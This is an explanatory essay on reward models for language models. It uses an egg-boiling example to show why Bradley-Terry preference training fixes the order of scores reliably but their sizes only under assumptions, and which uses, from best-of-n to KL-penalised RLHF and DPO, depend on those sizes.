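# When a reward model's ranking can be trusted and its score sizes cannot

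## How a reward model turns choices into numbers

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, its score, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. Developers train it on human choices between answers, then use the scores to pick out good answers or to teach a language model to write them. The best-known such procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model, which researchers call the policy, by sampling answers and scoring them. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program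 can check the result.

A choice between two answers gives ordinal information, which is which answer is better but not by how much. The difference between two scores looks like cardinal information, which is how much better one outcome is than another, on a scale where gaps can be compared. The order of a reward model's scores can be reliable even when the distances between them are not.

### One prompt, three answers

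Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A gives times for a soft and a hard yolk, counted from when the water boils. Answer B is "about ten minutes". Answer C recommends microwaving the egg in its shell, which can make it explode. A rater prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. She may have thought A and B were nearly equal and C was alarming, but she supplies only those three choices, which don't record preference strength, meaning how much a person prefers one answer to another.

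A reward model trained on many such choices might return 2 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. The order matches the rater's, but the scores also make the gap between B and C twice the gap between A and B, which the rater never indicated.

OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT this way. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise choices, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs together, so they kept each prompt's pairs in one batch. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Labelers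 preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so scores obtained this way are clearly useful.

Some developers also ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, but according to Lambert, they most commonly reduce those ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and this design doesn't give the number a unit.

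### What numbers on a scale can mean

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information the scale records.

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. First and second may be a tenth of a second or ten minutes apart. Relabelling places 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 2, 3 and 10 would still report the order correctly, as would any other monotone transformation, meaning any change that keeps the order. But such a change can alter how averages compare. If one team takes places 1 and 4 and another takes 2 and 3, both average 2.5. After the relabelling, the averages are 5.5 and 2.5, so the tie becomes a clear win for the second team. The middle runner stays in the middle,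 which is why Stevens allowed medians on ordinal scales but not, strictly, means.

Celsius temperature is an interval scale, which means that equal steps represent equal differences in temperature. Only affine transformations, which multiply every value by one positive constant and then add a constant, preserve this property. Converting to Fahrenheit is an example. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 °C become 50, 68 and 86 °F, which are still equally spaced. Ratios of the readings themselves are meaningless because the zero point is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same two readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

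Length is a ratio scale. Because it has a true zero, changing units from inches to feet, for example, can only multiply every value by a positive constant. A two-metre plank is therefore twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit.

Stevens did not want to be too strict about computing means on ordinal scales. He observed that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that people computed means on them anyway, often with useful results, though the results are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Questionnaires that ask for agreement from 1 to 7 raise the same doubt, because nobody has shown that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Stevens's classification was generally accepted, although philosophers and scientists have argued a good deal about its wider implications.

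### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to distances, a reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1929 on playing strengths in tournaments, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength as the score r, which gives

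$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Its only input here is the score gap, the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Answers A and B have a gap of 1, so raters should choose A over B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 1/1.368, or about 73% of the time. The rate at which two raters agree with each other is lower, about 61% if each independently picks A with probability 0.73. The score gap is also the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

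A reward model learns one function of the text, shared across all prompts, whereas a tennis ranking keeps a separate number for each player. The model can therefore score an answer that nobody has compared with any other.

Training looks for the function that makes the observed choices most probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

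| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Implied rate of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

When a rater picks A over B, widening the gap between their scores lowers the loss on that choice. It also raises the loss on every choice of B over A, which limits how wide the gap gets. Suppose that 73 raters out of 100 pick A and 27 pick B. The average loss is 0.69 with a gap of 0 and falls to 0.58 with a gap of 1. With a gap of 2 it rises to 0.67, because the added loss on the 27 choices of B outweighs the reduction on the 73 choices of A. The best gap is almost exactly 1. The size of the gap therefore comes from how often raters disagree, and raters never report how much better A is.

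Adding 100 to every score for the egg prompt moves A, B and C from 2, 1 and −1 to 102, 101 and 99. The gaps are still 1, 2 and 3, so every entry in the loss stays the same and training doesn't favour either set of scores. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores before reinforcement learning so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0.

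The shift can also differ from prompt to prompt, because the comparisons are always between answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 on the egg question and a score of 1 on a tax question do not show that the egg answer is better. NVIDIA warns users about this in the model card for *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, saying that a higher score indicates higher quality only among answers to the same prompt.

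Doubling the scores does change the loss, because the gap between A and B grows to 2 and the implied rate of choosing A over B rises from 73% to 88%. If its assumptions hold, the Bradley-Terry model therefore fixes the unit of the scores as well as the relative sizes of the gaps, whereas the unit of the Celsius scale is set by convention. This result depends on the logistic curve, and a different curve would give different gaps for the same choices.

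The usual check on a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on labelers from their training groups and 69.6% on labelers they had never learned from. Ranking accuracy does not test the sizes of the scores. Changing the scores of answers A, B and C from 2, 1 and −1 to 2, 1.9 and −50 leaves it unchanged, although the implied rate at which people prefer A to B drops to 52%. Detecting the change requires a test of calibration, which compares the preference rates implied by score gaps with the rates observed in people's choices.

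### How developers use the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With the three egg answers, n is 3 and the user gets A. Rejection sampling also selects the top-scoring answers, but developers then train the policy on them.

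Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process can find text that scores well and reads badly, so developers charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

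where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute the divergence, one takes each answer the policy writes, asks how many times likelier the policy makes it than the starting model did, and averages the logarithms. It is zero for a policy that has not moved. The constant β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

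This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the starting model gave A, B and C a third each, the solution with β = 1 gives them 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. With β = 2, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is larger, and the shares are about 55%, 33% and 12%. Adding 100 to all three scores changes nothing here either, since Z(x) cancels it out. For real language, Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which takes too much computation, so developers approach the solution step by step with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT.

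Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round, so that it expresses the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt. Put the expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the gap, and Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the human choices and the two language models alone:

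$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}\right).$$

The policy now also serves as a reward model. If training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the implied score gap is β log 4. With β = 1, the gap is 1.39, which means A is chosen over B 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, the gap is 0.14 and the rate is 53%. A policy trained with a low β therefore has to move much further to fit the same choices. Each training step also gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

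*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the DPO loss builds in a penalty through its comparison with the starting model, rather than adding one as a separate term. DPO is easier to run than reinforcement learning, and *RewardBench 2*, which introduces a benchmark for reward models, mentions reports that simpler, direct methods like it work better in many cases. Reward models are still used throughout post-training.

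Stevens's test for telling scales apart applies to all of these uses. The test is to replace the scores 2, 1 and −1 with any other numbers in the same order, such as 2, 1.9 and −50, and see whether the user still receives the same answer or training still produces the same policy. If the result never changes, the use needs only the ranking; otherwise it also depends on the distances between scores, which no rater reported.

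## What comparisons can and cannot determine

No learning algorithm can use training data to distinguish two sets of scores that would have led raters to make the same choices at the same rates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much two such sets can differ for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply.

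They describe a data source as a function f that takes the true reward and returns the data it would generate. Rewards that generate the same data form a group, and an algorithm that fits the data perfectly may settle on any member of the group. A use of the reward is a second function, g, which might return a trained policy. The data suffice for that use if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all rewards } R_1, R_2,$$

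so that every reward in a group gives the same result.

Suppose a rater who never makes mistakes ranks the three egg answers A above B above C. The scores 2, 1 and −1 fit this ranking, and so do 2, −0.9 and −1. A has the highest score in every set that fits the ranking, so the ranking is enough to pick the best answer. Now suppose the choice is between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. The coin flip averages 0.5 under both sets of scores, but B scores 1 under the first and −0.9 under the second, so the ranking doesn't determine which option is better.

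An algorithm can't resolve ambiguity in the data by using the data alone. Even a better algorithm therefore can't recover score sizes from a ranking unless it adds an assumption.

### Noiseless choices, noisy choices and gambles

Skalse and colleagues study agents that act in steps. Each step from one state to another earns a reward, and a trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Raters compare either complete trajectories or fragments of them.

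Comparisons cannot determine the reward for a step that never occurs. Comparisons of complete trajectories also cannot rule out some potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Over a complete trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ has the same value k at every starting state, every return falls by k and no comparison changes.

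| What raters compare | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with logistic noise | Only changes to impossible steps |
| Complete trajectories, with logistic noise | Potential shaping with equal starting values; changes to unreachable steps |
| Fragments, without noise | At least multiplication by a positive constant, at most any monotone transformation that keeps zero at zero; changes to impossible steps |
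| Complete trajectories, without noise | At least potential shaping with equal starting values, multiplication by a positive constant and changes to unreachable steps |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories | Exactly potential shaping with equal starting values, multiplication by a positive constant and changes to unreachable steps |

Comparisons of fragments give more information than comparisons of complete trajectories because a rater can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, which shows whether the step's reward is positive. Noiseless comparisons of fragments can also give some information about the sizes of rewards. If a rater prefers two steps worth x and y to a single step worth z, then x + γy is larger than z, where γ is the discount factor. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some environments such comparisons determine everything about the rewards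 except their unit, and that in others they determine only the order and sign of the individual rewards. A standard reward model scores a whole answer at once, so there are no steps to add up, and any monotone transformation of the scores would fit a noiseless ranking equally well.

Noisy raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, except that a known constant β multiplies the difference in returns and so sets the noise level. Raters who make mistakes supply more information than raters who don't. A perfect rater picks A over B every time, whether A is slightly or much better, so the choices don't show the size of the gap. A rater with logistic noise makes more mistakes when the answers are close, so the error rate measures the gap.

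Skalse and colleagues warn that with many other kinds of noise, a rater's choices don't show how much better one answer is than another. For example, a rater might pick the worse answer 27% of the time whatever the answers are, perhaps because she misreads the buttons. She would then choose the better answer 73% of the time in every pair, so even unlimited choices from her would give only the order of the answers.

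A rater's choices between gambles can determine the relative sizes of her score differences even if those choices contain no noise. For example, she might choose between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If her true scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and −1, she is indifferent when 2p − (1 − p) = 1, so p is two thirds. If they are 2, 1.9 and −50, she is indifferent only when p is about 0.998. Any affine transformation of the scores leaves p unchanged, so lotteries determine utility up to an affine transformation, a result that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Standard preference data for language models contain choices between two texts and no lotteries, so any information about sizes has to come from noise in the raters' choices.

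The theorems assume unlimited data and raters whose choices follow the model used in learning. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets are finite and often small, and that people are unlikely to fit the model perfectly.

### The curve that converts rates into gaps

Statisticians call the curve that turns score gaps into choice rates a link function. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve, and the older Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal curve, also known as probit. Either curve can be derived by assuming that an answer's appeal to the rater on each occasion is its score plus random noise, and that she picks whichever answer appeals more. The curve is probit if the noise is normally distributed and logistic if it follows the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed to one side. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives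 the Bradley-Terry formula as a special case that holds only under particular assumptions about how scores are distributed.

Nobody observes the disturbances, and the choice of curve affects the result, for example when raters choose A over B 73% of the time and D over E 99% of the time.

| Link function | Gap at 73% | Gap at 99% | Ratio of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (rate = 0.5 + gap) | 0.23 | 0.49 | 2.1 |
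| Probit | 0.61 | 2.33 | 3.8 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.6 |
| Cauchy | 0.88 | 31.8 | 36 |

Each row uses a different unit, so only the ratios are comparable. Even between the two standard curves, the ratio changes from 3.8 to 4.6. The Cauchy curve, which corresponds to occasional enormous disturbances, shows how much an assumption about rare events can change the result. In every row, D leads E by more than A leads B.

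More data can test the curve because gaps must add up. Suppose raters choose A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C 88.1% of the time. Under the logistic curve, these rates correspond to gaps of 1 and 2, so the gap from A to C must be 3 and raters should choose A over C 95.3% of the time. The probit curve, fitted to the same two rates, predicts 96.4%. Distinguishing these predictions with reasonable confidence takes about 1,500 judgements of A against C, even if the other two rates are known exactly. According to Fang and colleagues, statisticians have also begun to study models that leave the link function unspecified.

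Sometimes no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the preferences exactly. A rater who ranks A above B and B above C, but misreads the buttons 27% of the time, chooses A over B, B over C and A over C at the same rate, 73%. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on the pairs A and B, and B and C, gives each pair a gap of 1, which implies a gap of 2 between A and C. If A and C are compared as often as the other two pairs, the best-fitting gap between them falls to about 1.4. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the size of the gap depends on which pairs the developers chose to collect. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when no Bradley-Terry model reproduces the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution from which developers sample the answers.

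### One judgement per pair

Choice rates are hard to obtain, and judgement counts measure large score gaps least precisely, even with 100 judgements of the same pair. If the true rate is 99%, all 100 judgements agree with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, so the estimated gap is infinite. With one dissenting judgement the estimate is 4.60, with two it is 3.89, and with three it is 3.48. For a pair that splits 73 to 27, one changed judgement moves the estimate by only about 0.05.

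*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that in many practical cases there is only one judgement per pair. Taken alone, each such pair has an observed preference rate of 0% or 100%, and the fitted gap between the two scores would grow forever unless something limits it.

Even a ranking of nine answers to a prompt gives no finite Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap between any two of them. Fang and colleagues describe a condition, which Ford proved in 1957, that finite estimates require. However one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. A single ranking fails this condition because its top answer has never lost.

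### Separating strength from consistency

Even plentiful judgements would also leave the scale of the rewards ambiguous. The chance that a rater chooses A over B can be modelled as σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where β is her sensitivity, meaning how reliably she responds to a given difference. A gap of 2 with a sensitivity of 1 and a gap of 1 with a sensitivity of 2 both give a chance of 88%. The data determine only the product of gap and sensitivity, and Skalse and colleagues could recover the scale only because they took β as known. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training sets β to 1, so it in effect measures gaps in units of the raters' inconsistency.

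If raters are equally sensitive on every question, their sensitivity affects only the unit of the scores, and the ratios between score gaps stay the same. But raters may be alert for the egg question and tired by the time they reach the tax question. Rates of 88% on the egg question and 73% on the tax question could then reflect a difference in attention, even if the preferences are equally strong.

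Pooling raters with different sensitivities also distorts the ratios between score gaps within a single prompt. Suppose that half the raters have a sensitivity of 3 and half a sensitivity of 0.3. At a true gap of 1, they choose the better answer 95% and 57% of the time. The average is 76%, which gives an estimated gap of 1.17 in a Bradley-Terry model. At a true gap of 2, the average is 82% and the estimated gap is 1.53. The estimate grows by less than a third when the true gap doubles. Pooling still preserves the order of the answers, because the average rate rises with the true gap.

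Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, let sensitivity vary during training. Standard DPO uses one fixed β, often 0.1, for every comparison. MixDPO draws β from a distribution and averages the choice probability over it:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\big].$$

Here Δr is log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for the chosen answer minus the same quantity for the rejected answer, and training adjusts the distribution p(β) together with the policy. The team tried log-normal and gamma distributions for p(β). They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on PRISM, a dataset with more than 1,500 annotators that covers controversial and value-laden topics. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The trained model won 51.1% of the time with DPO, 59.6% with the log-normal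 version and 62.3% with the gamma version. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the log-normal version scored about 2 points higher than DPO, while the gamma version scored 11 points lower with Pythia and 17 points lower with Llama-3.2-1B.

The learned spread of β fell quickly on the Anthropic data and stayed wider on PRISM. Imai and colleagues interpret the spread as a measure of how much preference strength varies in a dataset. Choices alone don't seem enough to show this, since careless raters or raters who want different things would also widen the spread.

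The team's model assumes that all raters share one notion of quality and differ only in how sensitive they are to it. The team acknowledges that this is a simplification.

### What sets the sizes in practice

Trained reward models return finite score gaps partly because they generalise between pairs. Suppose that 100 different prompts each have one judgement between a plain answer and a slightly clearer one, and that raters choose the clearer answer 73 times. One judgement is not enough to estimate a pair's choice rate. But a network that treats the 100 pairs as alike has to give them all roughly the same gap, so they serve as repeated judgements of one another, and the gap that fits best is about 1. A network that memorised each pair separately would push 73 gaps towards plus infinity and 27 towards minus infinity.

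*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical theory, which gives each item its own free parameter, doesn't carry over directly to a single network that scores every prompt and answer. Kaufmann and colleagues argue in an appendix that such a network learns something about the strength of preferences. The training loss rewards accurate choice probabilities, which depend on the gaps between scores, and because the network is smooth, what it learns from one pair also affects its scores for similar pairs. They add that if the learned gaps were arbitrary, RLHF would struggle to produce policies that work well. This last argument is weaker, because some uses of a reward need only the ranking.

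Kaufmann and colleagues' better evidence comes from simulations in which they knew the true utilities. They measured the correlation between the absolute sizes of the true and predicted gaps, and for ordinary Bradley-Terry training it was reliably above zero. This held even in a simulation without choice noise, where choice rates could not reveal the sizes, so the information must have come from the form of the network and the features of the items. For example, if a score has to be a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, choices that trade one against the other reveal the relative weights. They call preference strength learned this way indirect and potentially unreliable. Learning it also depends on comparisons that connect the items. Training only on comparisons of poems with poems and code with code gives no basis for comparing a poem with a program.

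Regularisation, which penalises extreme scores, also keeps the gaps finite. For a pair with one judgement, adding a penalty of 0.1 times the squared gap to the loss makes the best gap about 1.2, while a penalty of 0.01 times the squared gap makes it about 2.8. With label smoothing, which trains the model towards a rate below 100%, a target of 90% gives a gap of about 2.2. The developer's setting determines the gap in each case, so two isolated pairs with one judgement each get the same gap, however strongly each rater felt.

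Training time has a similar effect. The size of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that this factor shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident. It never reaches zero, so the gap on a pair with one judgement keeps growing, but ever more slowly. In the simplest case, where each small step moves the gap directly, a run that reaches a gap of 2.2 would reach 4.6 after ten times as much training and 6.9 after a hundred times as much.

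Pairs also grow apart at different speeds. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analysed the update that a single pair produces. Before a reward model returns a score, it turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation h, and a final layer takes a weighted sum of them. Xie and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption about the network,

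$$\text{size of update} \;\le\; \big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\cdot k\,\lVert h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rVert,$$

where d is the current score gap and k depends on the network. For the final layer alone the relation is exact, with k equal to 1. It follows that if training changes only that layer, a small step widens the gap in proportion to the square of the distance between the representations. A pair twice as far apart gains four times as much from the same judgement.

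To check the effect, the team grouped pairs with nearly the same score gap and found that updates within each group grew with distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled answer pairs, the reasoning pairs were closest together and produced the weakest updates. The model represents a correct program and a copy with one fatal bug almost identically, but it represents a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request very differently. The buggy program may be as clearly the worse answer as the compliant one, but training separates its score from the better answer's more slowly.

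Xie and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to distant pairs and more to close ones. Accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose in all four of their experiments, from 75.4% to 80.7% with the small language model gemma-2b-it, although accuracy in some other categories fell slightly. The distance between representations can therefore affect even the ranking. The team did not compare score gaps with preference strength, but the formula gives good reason to expect that the gaps are distorted too. Evening out the updates removes one source of that distortion but adds no information about how strongly raters felt.

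### Comparing the differences themselves

Another way to obtain sizes is to ask raters to compare differences, for example whether A's lead over B is larger or smaller than B's lead over C. The answers are still ordinal. *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (Suppes and Winet, 1955) proves that, under certain axioms, such an ordering of differences fixes utility up to an affine transformation, the same precision that lotteries give.

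With only three answers, the gain is modest. Setting A at 2 and C at −1 fixes the zero and the unit, which are arbitrary. If the rater says that B's lead over C is larger than A's lead over B, then B lies between 0.5 and 2, which rules out −0.9 but not 1.9. More answers narrow the range. If the rater finds an answer M for which A's lead over M equals M's lead over C, then M is at 0.5, and an answer halfway between A and M is at 1.25. Ten rounds of halving would place B to within about 0.003 without anyone having to state a number.

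The axioms state when this works. As Kaufmann and colleagues summarize them, the set of items must be rich enough to supply approximate midpoints, differences must add up consistently, and no difference may be infinitely large compared with another. A rater violates the last condition if she thinks that no number of improvements in wording could add up to the gap between a safe answer and one that leads to an exploding egg. No ordinary numerical scale represents her preferences.

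Choice rates could in principle show which gaps between answers are larger. If the same rising curve relates gap size to choice rate for every pair, a pair with a 99% rate has a larger gap than a pair with a 73% rate, whatever the curve's shape. Enough answers and repeated judgements would then determine the relative sizes of the gaps without the logistic assumption. But sensitivity would have to be the same for every pair, and it would not be with tired or mixed groups of raters. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe Suppes's general position similarly, saying that utility represents differences in preference but the evidence for it still comes from choices.

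Developers can also ask raters how much better one answer is than another, or infer this from behaviour, as Kaufmann and colleagues do with response times and agreement between annotators. Either signal has to rank the true differences correctly. If it does so across prompts as well as within them, it can show that the best egg answer beats its runner-up by more than the best tax answer beats its own. Each prompt's scores still have their own zero point, so the two best answers can't be compared with each other.

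## Which decisions need only the order

Suppose three reward models rank the same three answers to a prompt in the same order. All three give the worst answer 0 and the middle answer 1, but the first gives the best answer 2, the second gives it 4 and the third gives it 1.5. The table shows what happens when a developer uses each set of scores.

| Use | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores 4, 1, 0 | Scores 1.5, 1, 0 |
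|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Best answer | Best answer | Best answer |
| Choosing between the middle answer and an even gamble on the best and worst | Tie | Gamble | Middle answer |
| Training from a uniform starting model with a KL penalty of weight 1 (shares of best, middle and worst) | 67%, 24%, 9% | 94%, 5%, 2% | 55%, 33%, 12% |

Best-of-n needs only the order, because it picks the highest-scoring sample regardless of the margin. If the starting model writes each of the three answers a third of the time, best-of-four returns the best one with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%, under all three sets of scores. Rejection sampling also needs only the order if developers keep the top answer to each prompt. If they instead pool the answers to all prompts and keep the highest-scoring tenth, they need an order that holds across prompts, which comparisons within prompts don't supply.

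The gamble is worth the average of the best and worst scores, which is 1, 2 or 0.75, while the middle answer is always worth 1. Reinforcement learning also maximises an average score. With a single prompt and no penalty, the sizes don't matter, because the policy with the highest average always gives the top answer. A KL penalty makes them matter, because the penalty grows as the policy concentrates on one answer. The sizes then determine how much more one answer gains than another, but the answer with the higher score always gains more relative to its starting probability, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

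Much of the difference between 67% and 94% comes from the unit of the scores. A developer can cap the policy's drift from the starting model instead of penalizing it, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that the two methods produce the same policies when their settings match. The policy that gives the best answer 67% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.27 from the starting model. If the cap is set at that level, the scores 4, 1 and 0 produce a policy that gives the three answers 69%, 19% and 12% of the time. The remaining difference, between 67% and 69%, comes from the ratio of the gaps between the scores, which stays the same when the unit changes.

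Score sizes also affect how fast a policy learns. In the simplest case, where all answers start equally likely and training adjusts each one's probability separately, the push towards the best answer is proportional to how far its score exceeds the average. That gap is 1 for the scores 2, 1 and 0, and 2.3 for 4, 1 and 0. Dividing every score by 1,000 would leave ranking accuracy unchanged but make the push 1,000 times weaker. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that low score variance hampers RLHF, however accurate the reward model is.

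### Order consistency

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model only has to rank. Developers use it to find better answers, so a learned reward r̂ needs what they call order consistency. For any two prompt-answer pairs, it must agree with the true reward r about which is better:

$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)(r_1-r_2)>0.$$

Any monotone transformation of the true reward passes this test. It may change the choice probabilities that the scores imply, but Sun and colleagues hold that it won't change the result of optimisation. They name two settings where this is so, optimisation by sampling (which includes best-of-n) and contextual bandits (problems in which an agent sees a situation and tries to take the single best action). The claim is right for both, but it fails for training with a KL penalty, where changing the scores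 from 2, 1, 0 to 4, 1, 0 preserves their order but leads to a different policy.

When only the order matters, developers can assume much less about their raters. Sun and colleagues require only that raters choose the better response more often as the true gap between two responses grows. The rate of correct choices can follow any rising curve between 50% and 100%, including the logistic and probit curves.

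Developers can also drop the Bradley-Terry loss. Instead, Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two examples, labeling the chosen answer a win and the rejected answer a loss, and training an ordinary classifier to predict wins. The log-odds of winning then serve as the score, which reflects how often an answer beats a typical opponent rather than how far it leads a particular one. Because the classifier handles one answer at a time, developers can use standard methods such as decision trees.

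The team compared the two approaches in over 12,000 experimental setups. They used six base language models and two datasets, varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000, and varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators, which gave them a "true" score for every answer. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of up to 500 answers. The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley-Terry models, and the quality of their picks fell less as the share of wrong labels rose, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

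Sun and colleagues evaluated every setup with best-of-n, partly because running PPO for each one would have taken too much computation. Their results are good evidence that a model trained to rank does well at a task that requires only ranking. They don't show whether the classifier's scores would also work in reinforcement learning.

Comparisons between answers to different prompts improved the reward models, most of all when the answers to any one prompt were close in quality. A simulated annotator can make such comparisons easily because it scores every answer on one scale. It is much less clear that a person could say whether an answer about eggs is better than an answer about tax.

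### Trade-offs between prompts

Even a complete order of answers across prompts isn't enough to choose between policies. Suppose two prompts are equally common and each has three answers, scored as in the table. One policy gives the best answer to the first prompt and the worst to the second, while another gives the middle answer to both. This is like the earlier gamble, except that chance decides which prompt a user sends. If the best answers score 2, the policies have the same average score. The first policy's average is higher than the second's if the best answers score 4 and lower if they score 1.5, even though the order of all six answers is the same in each case.

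In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a developer who has preferences between whole models, but whose data record only which of two answers to a prompt is better. Their proof, which needs two prompts, shows that no algorithm can use such data to find the developer's preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

1. Let two models give the same answers to everything except one question about eggs and one about tax. Model 1 has the better egg answer and model 2 has the better tax answer.
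2. Imagine two developers who agree on which answer to each question is better. One cares more about the egg question and prefers model 1. The other cares more about the tax question and prefers model 2.
3. Both developers would label every pair of answers the same way, so their datasets are identical.
4. An algorithm that receives identical data returns the same model, which is the wrong one for one of the developers.

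More data of the same kind wouldn't help. But the proof depends on a forced choice. If a third model gave both of the better answers, both developers would prefer it, and the order would be enough to find it.

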